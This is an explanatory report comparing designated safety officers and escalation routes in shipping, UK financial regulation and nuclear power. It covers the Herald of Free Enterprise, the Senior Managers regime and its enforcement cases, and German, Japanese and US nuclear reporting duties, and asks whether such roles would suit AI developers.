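# Designated safety officers with direct lines to boards and regulators: what other industries require and whether it would work in AI developers

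## Why warnings fail to reach the top, and three legal remedies

A designated officer is a named person whom a law or company policy charges with a safety or compliance duty. Examples include senior managers in UK finance, safety officers and responsible directors at nuclear operators, and compliance officers and money laundering reporting officers at banks. Some laws require a channel instead of a person. SB 53, a California law on advanced AI in force since January 2026, requires large developers to run an anonymous process through which certain employees can report dangers. All these arrangements are meant to support escalation, which means passing a warning from the person who notices a problem to people with the power to act on it. AI laws and AI companies have begun to create similar roles, but it is not obvious that the roles will work in AI companies.

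### The Herald of Free Enterprise and the designated person ashore

Shipping got its version of the role after the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise capsized on 6 March 1987. It had left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open, and water flooded the car deck. The official summary, *Flooding and capsize of ro-ro passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise*, puts the death toll at 193; the formal investigation under Mr Justice Sheen, which reported that September, had confirmed 188 deaths. The crewman whose job was to close the doors was asleep in his cabin, and the master could not see the doors from the bridge.

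Other masters in the company had seen the danger. A sister ship had sailed with its doors open in 1983, and in 1985 one master wrote to managers ashore to ask for lights on the bridge that would show whether the doors were shut. In comments that Sheen printed in his report, one manager asked whether the bridge needed an indicator to tell it that the deck storekeeper was awake and sober, and another remarked that the company already paid someone to do the job. The request went no further than these managers, although the lights were cheap. The company fitted them to its remaining ships within days of the disaster.

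The British government dealt with the known hazard directly by requiring all UK roll-on/roll-off passenger ships, from 1 January 1988, to have indicator lights and closed-circuit television on the bridge showing the state of the loading doors (Hansard, 1988). The minister also announced an independent accident investigation branch whose chief inspector would report directly to him. But the rule covered only loading doors, and the next neglected memo would be about a different hazard, for which no regulator could write a rule in advance.

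The government tried a different kind of rule for that problem. Regulations made in 1988 required the owners of certain UK passenger ships to nominate a "designated person ashore" to oversee the ships' operation, according to the UK Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *MSIS 2 International Management Code for the Safe Operation of Ships*, its instructions to the surveyors who audit shipping companies. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, had begun work on its own management standards in 1987, and the agency describes the loss of the Herald as a catalyst for that work. IMO adopted the resulting International Safety Management Code, or ISM Code, in November 1993. After the loss of the Estonia, the code became compulsory in July 1996 for ferries on regular services to European Union ports. It became compulsory for other ships on international voyages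 in July 1998 or July 2002, depending on their type.

Under Clause 4 of the IMO's *International Management Code for the Safe Operation of Ships* (1993), each company should, "as appropriate", name one or more people on land with direct access to "the highest level of management". Their responsibility and authority should include monitoring the safety and pollution aspects of each ship's operation and ensuring that the ship gets adequate resources and support from shore. Clause 3.3 requires the company to give them the resources to do this.

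The insurer ITIC interprets the clause as serving two purposes. The designated person carries information to the top, and his direct access makes it harder for an owner to plead ignorance after an accident. Before the Code, an owner could claim that he had left everything to a superintendent and had no personal knowledge of what happened aboard.

### Why a warning stops on its way up

Most of the reasons warnings fail to reach the top don't involve bad faith. A manager who hears twenty concerns in a week has to summarize them on one page for his own superior, and a hedged sentence about something that has not happened yet is the easiest to cut. After three or four rounds of summarizing, a warning about a specific danger has either become "some concerns about procedures" or been dropped.

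Warnings also fail because managers sincerely doubt them. The managers who turned down the indicator lights believed that the man responsible for the doors would close them, and on almost every sailing he did. Any warning about a rare failure meets this objection, since nearly all past experience counts against it.

Fear of blame acts earlier, when someone decides whether to write anything down. IMO's *Study on the effectiveness and effective implementation of the International Safety Management (ISM) Code* (2024), which four outside experts carried out for the organisation's secretariat, found that some seafarers expected to incriminate themselves and be punished if they reported an accident or near miss. One wrote that when a report traced the root cause to the office, the office would tell the crew to modify it, and that those who refused could lose their careers. An altered report is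 worse than a warning that never arrives, because it looks complete.

Targets do similar damage. An interviewee from one of the organisations that inspect ships on behalf of governments told the panel that some companies set a target of zero non-conformities (recorded departures from the Code) and press masters and crews to meet it. The master then fights every finding, and a target adopted to show safety ends up rewarding people for keeping quiet.

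The study cannot establish how common all this is. Of the roughly 270 seafarers who answered its survey (a total calculated from the study's percentages), 13 wrote of a "blame culture". They did so in free comments, so the figure is closer to a minimum than to an estimate of how many held that view. Several earlier studies of incident reporting at sea, which the panel cites, have similar findings.

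Ordinary filtering by managers who each look conscientious can stop most serious warnings from reaching the top. Suppose, hypothetically, that a warning has to pass through five managers, and each passes on 80% of the serious warnings they receive. Only about 33% (0.8⁵) would reach the top.

If the company adds a second route that independently carries half of all serious warnings to the top, a warning is lost only when both routes fail. The share that arrives is then 1 − (0.672 × 0.5), or about 66%, which is about twice the share that arrives by the first route alone. The table compares this with some other changes to the same invented company.

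| Arrangement | Serious problems that reach the top |
|---|---|
| Five managers, each passing on 80% | 33% |
| Five managers, each passing on 90% | 59% |
| Two managers, each passing on 80% | 64% |
| Five managers at 80%, plus an independent route that carries half | 66% |
| The same two routes, but the second carries every warning that the managers would have passed on anyway | 50% |
| The same two independent routes, but both rely on one person who notices half of the problems | 33% |
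| The same two independent routes, but that person notices nothing | 0% |

Much of the gain comes from independence. If the officer on the second route finds the same warnings convincing as the managers do, the two routes overlap and the total falls to 50%. Adding routes also doesn't help with a problem nobody saw. If both routes depend on one engineer who notices half of what goes wrong, the total drops back to the original 33%. The master of the Herald relied on the crewman at the doors in this way, and the indicator lights would have given the master a separate source of information.

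The calculation leaves out false alarms. Managers filter because directors cannot read everything, and if a second route forwarded every complaint, people would soon stop reading them. An officer with a line to the top therefore has to filter too, so some of the earlier doubts about filtering also apply to the officer. Shortening the chain to two managers works nearly as well as adding the second route and requires no new office, but it may be hard to do in a large company.

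### Three remedies and two lines

Laws have attacked the problem in three main ways.

An accountable manager is a designated officer who runs an activity and is held personally responsible if it goes wrong. The law leaves the chain of management unchanged but makes staying silent riskier for one person in it. This manager has the advantage of being able to fix a problem himself, but he also has the most to lose if it is recorded. If the law punishes him only for problems he knew about, he has a reason to avoid finding out, so the duty has to extend to problems he should have known about.

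The second route is an independent officer who checks an activity without running it and reports what he or she finds. This works to the extent that the officer has sources of information other than the managers under review. The usual complaint is that the officer may see a problem but have no power to correct it.

An internal reporting channel lets employees report a concern without going through their manager. It helps most at the start of the chain, because any employee can report a problem and the company no longer depends on one person to notice it. But it works only if employees are willing to use it, and the seafarers' comments give reasons why they might not be.

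Shipping's designated person is mostly an independent officer. The Maritime and Coastguard Agency tells its surveyors that management is responsible for running the safety system, while the designated person has a key role in monitoring it. In Australia, the role also serves as a reporting channel. In *Designated persons*, its guidance for domestic commercial vessels, the Australian Maritime Safety Authority asks that all crew be able to contact the designated person, though not around the clock, and that he or she be able to act on legitimate concerns.

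Each remedy also needs someone to receive the warning. A board line is a right or duty to report directly to the board of directors or one of its committees, and a regulator line is a right or duty to report directly to a public authority. The board can act at once, using the company's own money and staff, but it may share management's interest in not hearing the warning. A regulator does not share that interest, but it knows the business less well, and colleagues may tell officers less if those officers can report to it.

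Clause 4 gives the designated person something close to a direct line to the board, but no line to a regulator. The 2024 study recommended that the master, rather than the designated person, be able to report relevant breaches of the Code directly to the state whose flag the ship flies or the state whose port it is in. It also proposed a complaint procedure for reporting breaches to the authorities, modeled on the existing one for seafarers' working conditions.

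Companies often describe these roles using the "three lines" model of risk control, which the Institute of Internal Auditors last updated in 2020. The first line is operations, where the people who run an activity are responsible for controlling its risks. The second is oversight, usually a risk or compliance department that sets standards, advises the operators and challenges them. The third is internal audit, which examines the other two and reports to the board independently of management. An accountable manager belongs to operations and an independent officer to oversight or audit, while an internal reporting channel does not belong to any one line. The lines easily overlap in small organisations. Under IMO's Code, auditors should be independent of the area they audit "unless this is impracticable" because of the company's size and nature. The UK instructions allow the designated person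 to organise the internal safety audits, so the same person may oversee the system and arrange the check on that oversight. Most of the groups interviewed for the 2024 study thought these audits were of low quality, and said that some auditors never went aboard.

### Five questions for every case

A job title reveals little about whether a warning will arrive. The answers to these questions reveal more:

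- Who appoints the person, and who can remove him or her?
- What can he or she see?
- To whom must he or she report, and how fast?
- What happens if he or she stays silent?
- Who protects him or her?

The designated person ashore does poorly on most of them. The company appoints the designated person, and nothing in the Code restricts its power to remove them. Clause 4 gives the designated person a duty to monitor each ship but no express right to see documents. Under clauses 5 and 9, masters report defects in the safety system to "shore based management", and accidents and dangerous situations to "the Company". The company's own procedures determine whether the designated person gets a copy.

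The clause gives the designated person access to the highest level of management, but it doesn't require them to report on any particular occasion and sets no deadline. That access may also be inadequate when an owner hands a ship to a management firm, as many do, because the firm then counts as "the Company" under the Code. One seafarer complained to the IMO panel that the owner still controls the budget in such cases, so spare parts come late. The designated person can reach the management firm's chief executive, but nobody at the firm may be able to pay for the repair. The panel proposed that owners name their own contact for the designated person.

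The Code sets no penalty for a designated person who stays silent. If a serious defect is found, the UK authority can suspend or cancel the company's certificate, which invalidates its ships' certificates and exposes the ships to detention. This sanction is heavy, but it depends on an outside auditor finding what the designated person did not report. The Code also does not protect a designated person who speaks up. The UK instructions call independence "essential" and suggest that surveyors look at the safety training budget and the designated person's correspondence with the board. This is a sensible test of whether the person has real access to the board, but it happens at audits, not when someone has bad news to deliver.

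It is hard to say whether the role has made ships safer. The 2024 panel noted that safety at sea has generally improved since the Code came in, but the Code introduced audits, certificates and written procedures along with the designated person, and nobody has separated their effects. The panel asked for a review of the guidance on the role, including whether the designated person is "a role or a function". In June 2025 IMO's Maritime Safety Committee agreed to a comprehensive revision of the guidelines on implementing the Code, according to its summary of the *MSC 110th session*. A sub-committee began the work in July 2026, according to *IMO III 12*, a report by the classification society DNV. Guidelines can explain what the designated person is for, but giving masters a right to go straight to the authorities would require an amendment to the Code.

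## Named senior managers in UK finance

UK financial regulation holds the people who run the work responsible for it, unlike the designated person ashore, who monitors work that others run. The Senior Managers and Certification Regime requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to name the person responsible for each main part of the business. If that part breaks the rules, a regulator can fine that person or ban them from the industry.

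### Why Parliament wanted names

Parliament set up the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards in July 2012, after the scandal over the manipulation of LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate. Its final report, *Changing banking for good* (2013), found that top bankers had escaped accountability "by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decision-making". Regulators could rarely get past what the Commission called an accountability firewall, because decisions had usually been taken by a committee rather than an individual. Under the older Approved Persons Regime, regulators vetted people before they took up certain roles, but in practice nobody assigned those people meaningful responsibilities.

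Some of the ignorance was probably real. The Commission found that executives who best understood the risks were sometimes cut off from the board or lacked the standing to speak up. Whistleblowing was rare even where misconduct was prolonged and blatant, as with LIBOR.

The Commission therefore wanted to make ignorance a worse excuse and also to make it less common. For the first purpose it proposed assigning every key responsibility to a specific senior person, who would keep it even after delegating the work or putting the decision to a committee. For the second it proposed direct access to the board for the heads of risk, compliance and internal audit, and a named non-executive director to oversee whistleblowing. (A non-executive director sits on the board but does not manage the company.)

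Parliament enacted much of this in the Financial Services (Banking Reform) Act 2013. The regime took effect for banks on 7 March 2016, for insurers in December 2018, and for most other financial firms a year later.

### Approval, statements and maps

Two regulators run the regime. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the soundness of banks and insurers. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how financial firms treat customers and behave in markets. Their rules list "senior management functions", such as chief executive, head of finance and head of operations. The list also includes some non-executives, including the chairs of the board and its audit and risk committees.

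The firm chooses a candidate and must satisfy itself that he or she is fit for the job. It then applies to one or both regulators for approval. The PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) reports 1,360 applications, 1,146 approvals and 98 withdrawals in the year to September 2020. The regulators interviewed about 5% of candidates. The PRA had never formally rejected an application, but firms can withdraw one before a decision, and some of the withdrawals may have been rejections in effect.

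Each senior manager has a statement of responsibilities, which sets out what he or she is accountable for. The firm also keeps a management responsibilities map, a single document describing its management and governance arrangements. The regulators also list "prescribed responsibilities" that the firm must assign to someone, including outsourcing, the adoption of the firm's culture and the effectiveness of its whistleblowing arrangements. Together these documents are meant to prevent gaps between executives' responsibilities. They also give the regulator evidence, written before anything went wrong, of who was in charge.

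Each year, firms themselves certify that staff below senior manager level are fit for their roles if they could do significant harm. Firms must also ask a candidate's previous employers for references covering six years, so that people cannot escape a poor record by changing firms. Basic conduct rules apply to nearly everyone, and senior managers have extra ones.

### The duty of responsibility

Section 66A of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000* gives the FCA three grounds for finding a person guilty of misconduct, and section 66B does the same for the PRA. A person can break one of the regulator's conduct rules, or can be "knowingly concerned" in a breach by the firm. The third ground, usually called the duty of responsibility, applies only to senior managers. In its present form it has four elements:

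1. The person was a senior manager of the firm at the time.
2. The firm breached a relevant regulatory requirement, or continued to breach one.
3. The person was responsible for managing the activities in which the breach occurred.
4. The person did not take the steps that someone in that position could reasonably be expected to take to avoid the breach or stop it continuing.

Knowledge is not one of the elements, so an executive who never heard about a problem may still be liable if a competent person in the same job would have arranged to hear about it. The "knowingly concerned" ground does require knowledge, so managers still have an incentive under it not to ask about problems.

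The duty applies only when the firm has breached a requirement, so it does not cover a manager who takes a serious risk that no rule forbids. A manager who did everything reasonable to prevent a breach has not committed misconduct, even if one occurs. In judging what was reasonable, the PRA may consider the firm's size and complexity and whether the manager arranged and monitored any delegation properly.

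Parliament's original 2013 version put the burden of proof for the fourth element on the senior manager. Once the regulator had shown the first three elements, he was guilty unless he could satisfy the regulator that he had taken reasonable steps. The Commission had asked for this reversed burden because the manager knows what he did, while the regulator has to reconstruct it from emails and minutes.

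The government dropped the reversed burden of proof before it applied to any manager. HM Treasury's *Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2015), a paper on extending the regime to the whole financial industry, argued that the reversed burden would be disproportionate for the smaller firms about to join the regime, and for credit unions, which often rely on volunteers as senior managers. The government also wanted the same rule to apply to everybody. The *Bank of England and Financial Services Act 2016* moved the burden to the regulators from 10 May 2016.

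Lord McFall, who had sat on the Commission, accused the government of watering down the proposal, as Parallel Parliament's *Bank of England and Financial Services Bill [HL] Debate* (2015) records. The Treasury's own paper supports him a little. It estimated that the original regime would cover about 3,100 senior managers at banks and large investment firms, against 6,450 at credit unions and more than 90,000 in the sectors to be added. Parliament could have kept the reversed burden for the 3,100 and spared the volunteers. The Treasury answered that different rules for different firms would distort competition and let business move to wherever the rules were lighter. That argument supports consistent rules, but it does not show that the reversed burden was wrong for a large bank.

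The change matters most where records are poor. If nobody can establish what a manager did, he would have lost under the 2013 version but wins under the present one. But the reversed burden would also have given every manager a strong reason to document each decision for his own defence, and firms already complain about this kind of record-keeping under the present, milder rule.

### Routes that go around the manager

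The regime also contains some ways around the ordinary chain of management. One is Senior Manager Conduct Rule 4, which requires senior managers to disclose appropriately any information of which the FCA or PRA would reasonably expect notice. All staff must be open with the regulators, but senior managers must also volunteer information. This personal duty gives them a direct line to the regulators, and shipping's designated person has no comparable duty. The firm has a similar duty, but if its chief executive decides that it will keep quiet, the other senior managers must still disclose.

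The rule has no fixed deadline and no list of reportable events. A manager has to guess what the regulator would expect to know, often while the facts are still unclear, and the information may be about their own failure. The rule will work best when an executive learns of a problem in somebody else's area.

The money laundering reporting officer and the person responsible for compliance oversight also need approval as senior managers. Rule 4 therefore binds independent officers who check the business as well as the people who run it.

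The third route is an internal reporting channel overseen by a director. FCA rules require larger banks and insurers to appoint a non-executive director as whistleblowers' champion. The champion oversees the integrity, independence and effectiveness of the firm's whistleblowing arrangements, including the protection of staff who use them, and ensures that the board gets a report on them at least once a year. The champion does not have to handle individual cases. The Commission had wanted the champion to be personally accountable if a whistleblower suffered for speaking up. Firms must also tell their staff that they can go straight to the regulators.

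### Jes Staley and the anonymous letter

The first well-known case under the regime involved interference with this channel. In June 2016 Barclays received an anonymous letter criticising the recruitment of a senior employee and the part that the bank's chief executive, Jes Staley, had played in it. Staley thought the letter was an unfair attack and wanted to know who had written it. The bank's compliance staff told him he should not try to find out. In July, believing that the objection no longer applied, he told the bank's security team to identify the author, and it tried but failed.

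Barclays' board learned of this in early 2017, hired a law firm to investigate and told the regulators. On 11 May 2018 the FCA and PRA jointly fined Staley £642,430, after a 30% discount for settling early. They found that he had not acted with due skill, care and diligence. They said he had an obvious conflict of interest and should have kept his distance. They did not find that he lacked integrity, and he kept his job. The regulators also required Barclays to report to them each year on how it handled whistleblowing.

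The warning in this case did reach the top, and the compliance department recognised the danger and said so. But compliance staff could only advise the chief executive, who also had a security department that took his orders. An internal reporting channel needs protection above all from the most powerful person in the firm, and here the board and the regulators provided it afterwards.

Staley's second case concerned the duty to be candid with regulators. In October 2019 Barclays wrote to the FCA about Staley's relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Barclays said the two had not been close and that their last contact was well before Staley joined the bank. The FCA concluded that both statements were misleading and that Staley had recklessly approved them. The letter gave the FCA false reassurance because Barclays had relied on Staley for the facts. In October 2023 the FCA decided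 to fine him £1.8 million and ban him from senior roles in finance, citing Rule 4 among other breaches. He challenged the decision in the Upper Tribunal, which hears such cases afresh. In June 2025 the tribunal upheld the ban and reduced the fine to about £1.1 million.

### Carlos Abarca and the TSB migration

Carlos Abarca's case is closer to the regime's main purpose of making executives run their own areas properly. Abarca was chief information officer of TSB when the bank moved its customer accounts to a new computer platform in April 2018. The data transferred successfully, but the platform immediately failed. Many of TSB's 5.2 million customers had trouble with branch, telephone or online banking, and the bank did not return to normal until that December. In December 2022 the FCA and PRA fined TSB £48.65 million.

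On 13 April 2023 the PRA fined Abarca £81,620, also after a 30% discount. TSB had outsourced the work to SABIS, which belonged to the same Spanish banking group and relied on dozens of subcontractors. The PRA found that Abarca had not taken reasonable steps to ensure that TSB supervised this arrangement adequately. TSB had not properly reassessed SABIS's ability to do the job as the project went on. Before the launch, SABIS confirmed in writing that it was ready. Abarca did not do enough to question this confirmation, parts of which stated what SABIS expected its subcontractors to have done by the launch.

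This was a common kind of escalation failure. Some subcontractors had doubts, but managers further up received a reassuring summary instead. The PRA's decision means that an accountable manager cannot simply rely on such a summary and must ask what it is based on.

The penalty came five years after the failure and equalled less than 0.2% of the fine on the bank. Damage to reputation is likely to matter more to an executive than the money, but five years is a long time for others to wait to learn from the ruling.

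The regulators relied on conduct rules in both men's cases, not on the duty of responsibility in section 66A. One of the conduct rules for senior managers already requires them to take reasonable steps to make sure their area complies with regulatory requirements, which is close to the section 66A test. The long argument over the burden of proof was therefore about a provision that the regulators did not need in the regime's best-known cases.

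### Evidence of effect

The PRA's 2020 evaluation is the fullest official study of the regime. Early that year, the PRA sent a voluntary survey to 140 of the banks and insurers it regulates, and 120 replied. One part was for the senior manager who oversaw the regime at each firm, and the other was for the team that implemented it. Among the managers, 94% thought the regime had meaningfully improved the industry's behaviour, as did 96% of the teams.

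Reid, in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, an article for a professional body in finance, objected that the sample covered less than 10% of about 1,500 regulated institutions. This is a weak objection, since 120 well-chosen firms can represent 1,500 quite well. A more serious problem is that the respondents were responsible for making the regime work and were reporting on it to their own regulator. The PRA conceded this problem and advised caution.

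Firms seem to have found the regime better at clarifying who is responsible than at getting people to report problems. About 94% of firms reported a good effect on handovers between managers and 79% on the clarity of the board's responsibilities, compared with 61% for misconduct reporting and 47% for whistleblowing procedures.

The PRA also cited an annual survey by the Banking Standards Board, an industry body, which asked employees of its member firms whether their senior leaders took responsibility, especially when things went wrong. Agreement rose from 58% in 2016 to 66% in 2019. This is better evidence because the employees were judging their superiors. But the range of employees surveyed widened over those years, and the survey had no comparison group outside the regime, so other changes in banking might explain the rise.

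There is less evidence about discipline. Firms must tell the regulators when they warn, suspend, dismiss or cut the pay of someone for breaking the conduct rules. In about four and a half years the PRA received 16 such notices about senior managers, a total it called "modest", although firms had about 7,850 PRA senior management functions to fill. Firms also reported nearly 400 serious events between 2014 and 2018 for which they had cut someone's variable pay, but the rules on pay came before the regime, and the PRA could not show that the regime had added anything.

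None of this measures whether bad news now reaches a board or a regulator sooner than it did before 2016, the question that matters most for escalation.

### Few cases, slow approvals and defensive paperwork

The regime covers tens of thousands of managers, and people who want it to be tougher usually complain that it has punished very few of them. By the time it evaluated the regime, the PRA had opened investigations into 26 individuals since January 2016, and 16 were still open. Most of the completed cases concerned conduct under the older standards. The best-known outcomes since then are the two Staley penalties and the Abarca fine.

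The PRA replies that it uses the regime mainly in day-to-day supervision. In its letters to firms, it increasingly asks for the name of a senior manager who will fix a particular problem. Sam Woods, who heads the PRA, said in 2018 that it would ask which senior manager was "on the hook" for each of its priorities. In an internal survey in 2019, around 70% of supervisors said the regime had helped them to hold individuals to account. The PRA's reply is reasonable, because a named person who expects a follow-up call may well act without any fine. But the call works only if managers believe a fine could follow, and a small number of cases could mean either that the threat is effective or that managers have stopped fearing it.

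Firms complain about delay, among other things, because a new executive cannot start until a regulator has approved the appointment. The regulators have become much faster. According to the FCA (2026), it now decides 99.7% of applications within the legal limit of three months and 94.7% within two months. The PRA's figures are 100% and 98%.

Another is defensive behaviour. Half of the firms in the PRA's survey reported more risk aversion since the regime came in, and some blamed uncertainty about how much they had to document. Managers who may have to show years later that they took reasonable steps will keep records for that purpose, whether or not the records help run the bank. Still, 93% of firms thought people were making decisions at the right level, and the few that disagreed said people tended to push decisions too high. That is a drawback for a bank, but when the aim is to make sure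 concerns are escalated, it is less dangerous than leaving decisions too low.

Recruitment has suffered less than firms feared. In the same survey, 83% said the regime had not made senior roles hard to fill. However, some firms told the Treasury in 2025 that personal liability puts off candidates from abroad, particularly Americans.

### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

In July 2025 the Treasury, the FCA and the PRA each published proposals to lighten the regime, with the shared aim of cutting its burden on firms by 50%. The Treasury published its consultation response, *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026), on 22 April 2026, the same day the regulators published their final rules for the first phase. Most of those rules took effect two days later, and the rest followed in July and September (Regulation Tomorrow, *FCA and PRA finalise rules on SMCR phase 1 reforms*, 2026).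 The larger changes need an act of Parliament, which the government has promised to introduce when parliamentary time allows.

| Feature | Before the reforms | Change | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary cover for a vacancy | Approval needed within 12 weeks | Firm has 12 weeks to apply, and the stand-in can continue while waiting | In force since April 2026 |
| Approval of senior managers | Required for every one | Firms only notify the regulators for roles that the regulators choose | Needs legislation |
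| Time limit for a decision | Three months | Two months | Needs legislation, but the regulators already report against it |
| Statements of responsibilities | Detailed rules in the act | Regulators set the rules | Needs legislation |
| Notice of disciplinary action for breaches of conduct rules | Required by the act | Regulators decide what to require | Needs legislation |
| Annual certification of other staff | Required by the act | Regulators decide what to require | Needs legislation |

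Birketts' *What the reforms to the Senior Managers and Certification Regime mean* (2026), a law firm's guide for employers, describes the change to temporary cover. The Treasury's package does not change the duty of responsibility, which would still apply to managers whose appointments require only notification.

Most of the 58 respondents to the Treasury supported the reforms. A minority warned that firms might make unsuitable appointments under pressure from a parent company, and that regulators would lose track of who was leaving senior posts. The *Open Letter to the Dame Meg Hillier MP* (2025), from the campaign group Transparency Task Force to the chair of the House of Commons Treasury Committee, called the plans a dangerous departure from the protections adopted after the financial crisis.

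Ending prior approval would have a limited effect, given that by 2020 the PRA had never formally refused anyone. But regulators would lose the chance to make a firm reconsider before it appoints someone, which the withdrawals suggest is sometimes useful. Ending the statutory duty to report discipline could matter more. Firms told the Treasury that the duty caught trivial matters and that they did not know how regulators used the information. But it produced fewer than four notices a year about senior managers at PRA firms, and each gave the regulator information that a firm might have preferred to withhold. Much depends on what the regulators put in their own rules. The FCA said in April that it expected to consult on this second phase later in 2026.

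### Who answers for a bank's AI

The UK has no senior management function for AI. In 2022 the regulators asked whether they should create a specific responsibility for it, and most of those who replied thought the existing structure was enough, although some wanted guidance on what reasonable steps would mean. The FCA's *AI Update* of April 2024 also relied on the existing structure, under which the senior manager who runs an activity is responsible for the firm's use of AI in it, and the heads of operations and risk are also likely to be involved. The PRA is more specific about models, and since May 2024 it has expected banks that use their own models to set capital requirements to make a senior manager responsible for managing the risks of all their models, including AI.

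In a Bank of England and FCA survey published in November 2024, 84% of firms said that someone was accountable for their approach to AI, but 46% said they only partly understood the AI technologies they used. An accountable manager in one of those firms lacks the information needed to do the job properly.

*Artificial intelligence in financial services*, a Treasury Committee report published on 20 January 2026, criticised the Treasury, the Bank of England and the FCA for waiting to see what happened with AI. It asked the FCA to publish guidance by the end of 2026 on how consumer protection rules apply to AI, and on how much assurance senior managers must obtain to be able to defend themselves if AI causes harm. A week later the FCA opened a review of the longer-term effects of AI on retail finance, led by Sheldon Mills, one of its senior executives, with recommendations due to its board in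 the summer. The FCA still said it would rely on existing rules, including the Senior Managers Regime, rather than write new ones for AI.

Existing rules supply part of an answer. A bank executive who deploys a model from an outside developer is in much the same position as Abarca was with SABIS. The supplier knows far more than the customer and has a strong incentive to give a confident assurance. Under the PRA's reasoning in that case, the executive would have to ask what the assurance is based on and check whether it still holds as the system changes. It is harder to decide how far to check, because a bank can inspect a subcontractor's test results, but the developer of a general-purpose model may itself be unable to explain a particular output. The regime would also cover only the bank's executive. A developer that is not an authorised financial firm has no senior managers under the regime,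 so nobody there has a duty under Rule 4 to warn the FCA.

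## Safety officers and responsible directors at nuclear operators

Nuclear regulators get much of their information from operators, and Germany, Japan and the United States make different people responsible for providing it. Germany requires an independent officer who checks the plant manager's reports. Japan requires a licensed engineer whose safety instructions the operating staff must follow. The United States requires no special post but gives directors and senior executives a personal duty to notify the regulator.

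### Germany's nuclear safety officer

Germany's *Ordinance concerning the nuclear safety officer and the notification of nuclear incidents* (October 1992), usually known as AtSMV, requires the operator of a nuclear plant to appoint a safety officer in writing and keep one in post for as long as the plant operates. One officer can cover several facilities on the same site. The operator must tell the supervising authority about the appointment without delay, including the officer's position in the company. The company therefore chooses the person who will check it, but it must notify the authority in writing if that person's position changes or they leave.

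The safety officer's most clearly defined job is to check reports of safety events before the authority relies on them. The plant manager is responsible for each report, and the safety officer must check that it is correct and complete, according to the *Report by the Government of the Federal Republic of Germany* (2025), which the federal environment ministry (BMUKN) prepared for a review under the international Convention on Nuclear Safety. The officer also checks the plant's rating of the event on the seven-level international scale for nuclear events, which a specialist appointed by the ministry then reviews.

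This makes it harder for one manager to submit a softened report, since a second named person has to miss the change or go along with it. It helps less when the manager decides that an event is not reportable and writes nothing. Some of the officer's other duties partly fill that gap. The officer takes part in evaluating all operational occurrences at the plant, including those below the reporting threshold, and so can ask why the plant did not report one of them. The officer also helps assess whether events at other plants matter for this one, and exchanges experience with their safety officers. An officer who hears about a cracked pipe at another plant can check for one at their own without waiting for a colleague to raise it.

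The officer must also preserve evidence after a reportable event by keeping the defective parts and photographing and documenting the damage, so that others can later check the cause. Few laws on designated officers include such a duty. It is useful because a complete final report may take up to two years, and by then a plant would normally have repaired the damage and thrown away the broken part.

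*Statutory and regulatory framework*, a page on the German authorities' nuclear safety portal, explains that Section 4 of the ordinance sets out the officer's rights and duties in legally binding form. German law on similar posts shows what such rights can include. The Federal Immission Control Act, which covers pollution and major accident hazards at industrial plants, lets its officers take a serious disagreement with the plant manager straight to top management. It also forbids the employer to penalise them for doing their job and protects them from ordinary dismissal while they hold the post and for a year afterwards, which is much more than shipping's designated person gets.

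The ordinance sorts events by urgency. The table gives BMUKN's ten-year totals for power plants, including those being decommissioned.

| Category | Deadline for telling the authority | Kind of event | Events, 2015–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | Without delay | Acute safety deficiencies, or events that may need immediate action by the authority | 1 |
| E | 24 hours | Possible but not direct safety significance; cause must be found quickly | 7 |
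| N | Five working days | Low safety significance | 511 |

The portal's *Nuclear Safety Officer and Reporting Ordinance* gives a deadline of 10 working days for a fourth category, V, which covers events that the authority needs to know about for the plant's future safe operation.

More than 98% of the 519 reports concerned events of low significance, and only two events rated above zero on the international scale. The reporting threshold is deliberately low so that the authority learns of weaknesses well before an accident. This also makes reporting routine, and a manager who files several minor reports a year has less reason to see the next one as an admission of fault than a manager who has never filed any. The figures don't show how many events went unreported or whether managers put some in too low a category. Annual reports fell from 60 in 2015 to 29 in 2024, but Germany was closing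 its reactors over that period, the last three in April 2023, so the fall is not evidence of better or worse reporting.

The state authority that receives a report also passes it to the federal ministry, to a federal office that keeps a register of events, and to GRS, a technical organisation that works for the ministry. If the problem could arise at other plants, GRS writes a notice with recommendations. Every operator that receives the notice must then send its own authority a statement, mainly about how it will carry out the recommendations.

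### Japan's chief reactor engineer

Japan gives its officer more power over operations. A reactor operator must appoint a chief reactor engineer who holds a state licence for the role, normally obtained by passing a national examination. The engineer supervises the safety of the reactor's operation, and the law requires the people who operate the reactor to follow any safety instructions the engineer gives. The government can order the company to dismiss an engineer who breaks the law.

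A Japanese chief engineer can give instructions that reactor operators must obey, which independent safety officers usually cannot do. A German safety officer, for example, has to persuade someone to change what the control room is doing. However, the company still chooses, pays and promotes the chief engineer. The duty to obey also covers only those who operate the reactor, so it does not oblige headquarters to approve a repair or a maintenance contractor to hand over an honest record.

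The engineer's position inside the plant became a more pressing issue after the Fukushima accident of March 2011. In 2012 Japan replaced its regulator with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, which issued a standard for reviewing operators' safety rules in 2013. The standard requires the chief engineer to have enough authority to supervise safety and enough independence from superiors to do so without obstruction. But it explicitly allows the engineer to belong to the plant's own safety organisation, and so to work alongside the and colleagues he or she supervises. An advantage of this arrangement is that the engineer knows what is going on in the plant, which an outsider at headquarters might not.

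### The American duty on directors

In the US, a "director or responsible officer" of a nuclear company must notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates civil nuclear power, if they obtain information that reasonably indicates a dangerous defect or a breach of safety requirements. Congress created this duty in section 206 of the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974, and the NRC put it into effect with the Code of Federal Regulations' *Reporting of Defects and Noncompliance* (1977), known as Part 21. The rule applies to companies that build, own or run nuclear facilities and to those that supply their safety-related parts and services.

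A director is anyone lawfully appointed or elected to manage the company's affairs. A responsible officer is the president, a vice-president or anyone else with executive authority over the activities that the rule covers. The duty to notify the NRC comes with these positions, so a company cannot leave it unassigned or give it to somebody junior. Directors and responsible officers can ask someone else to send the notification but remain responsible for it. Several executives may have the duty at once, and each must notify the NRC unless he or she actually knows that somebody already has.

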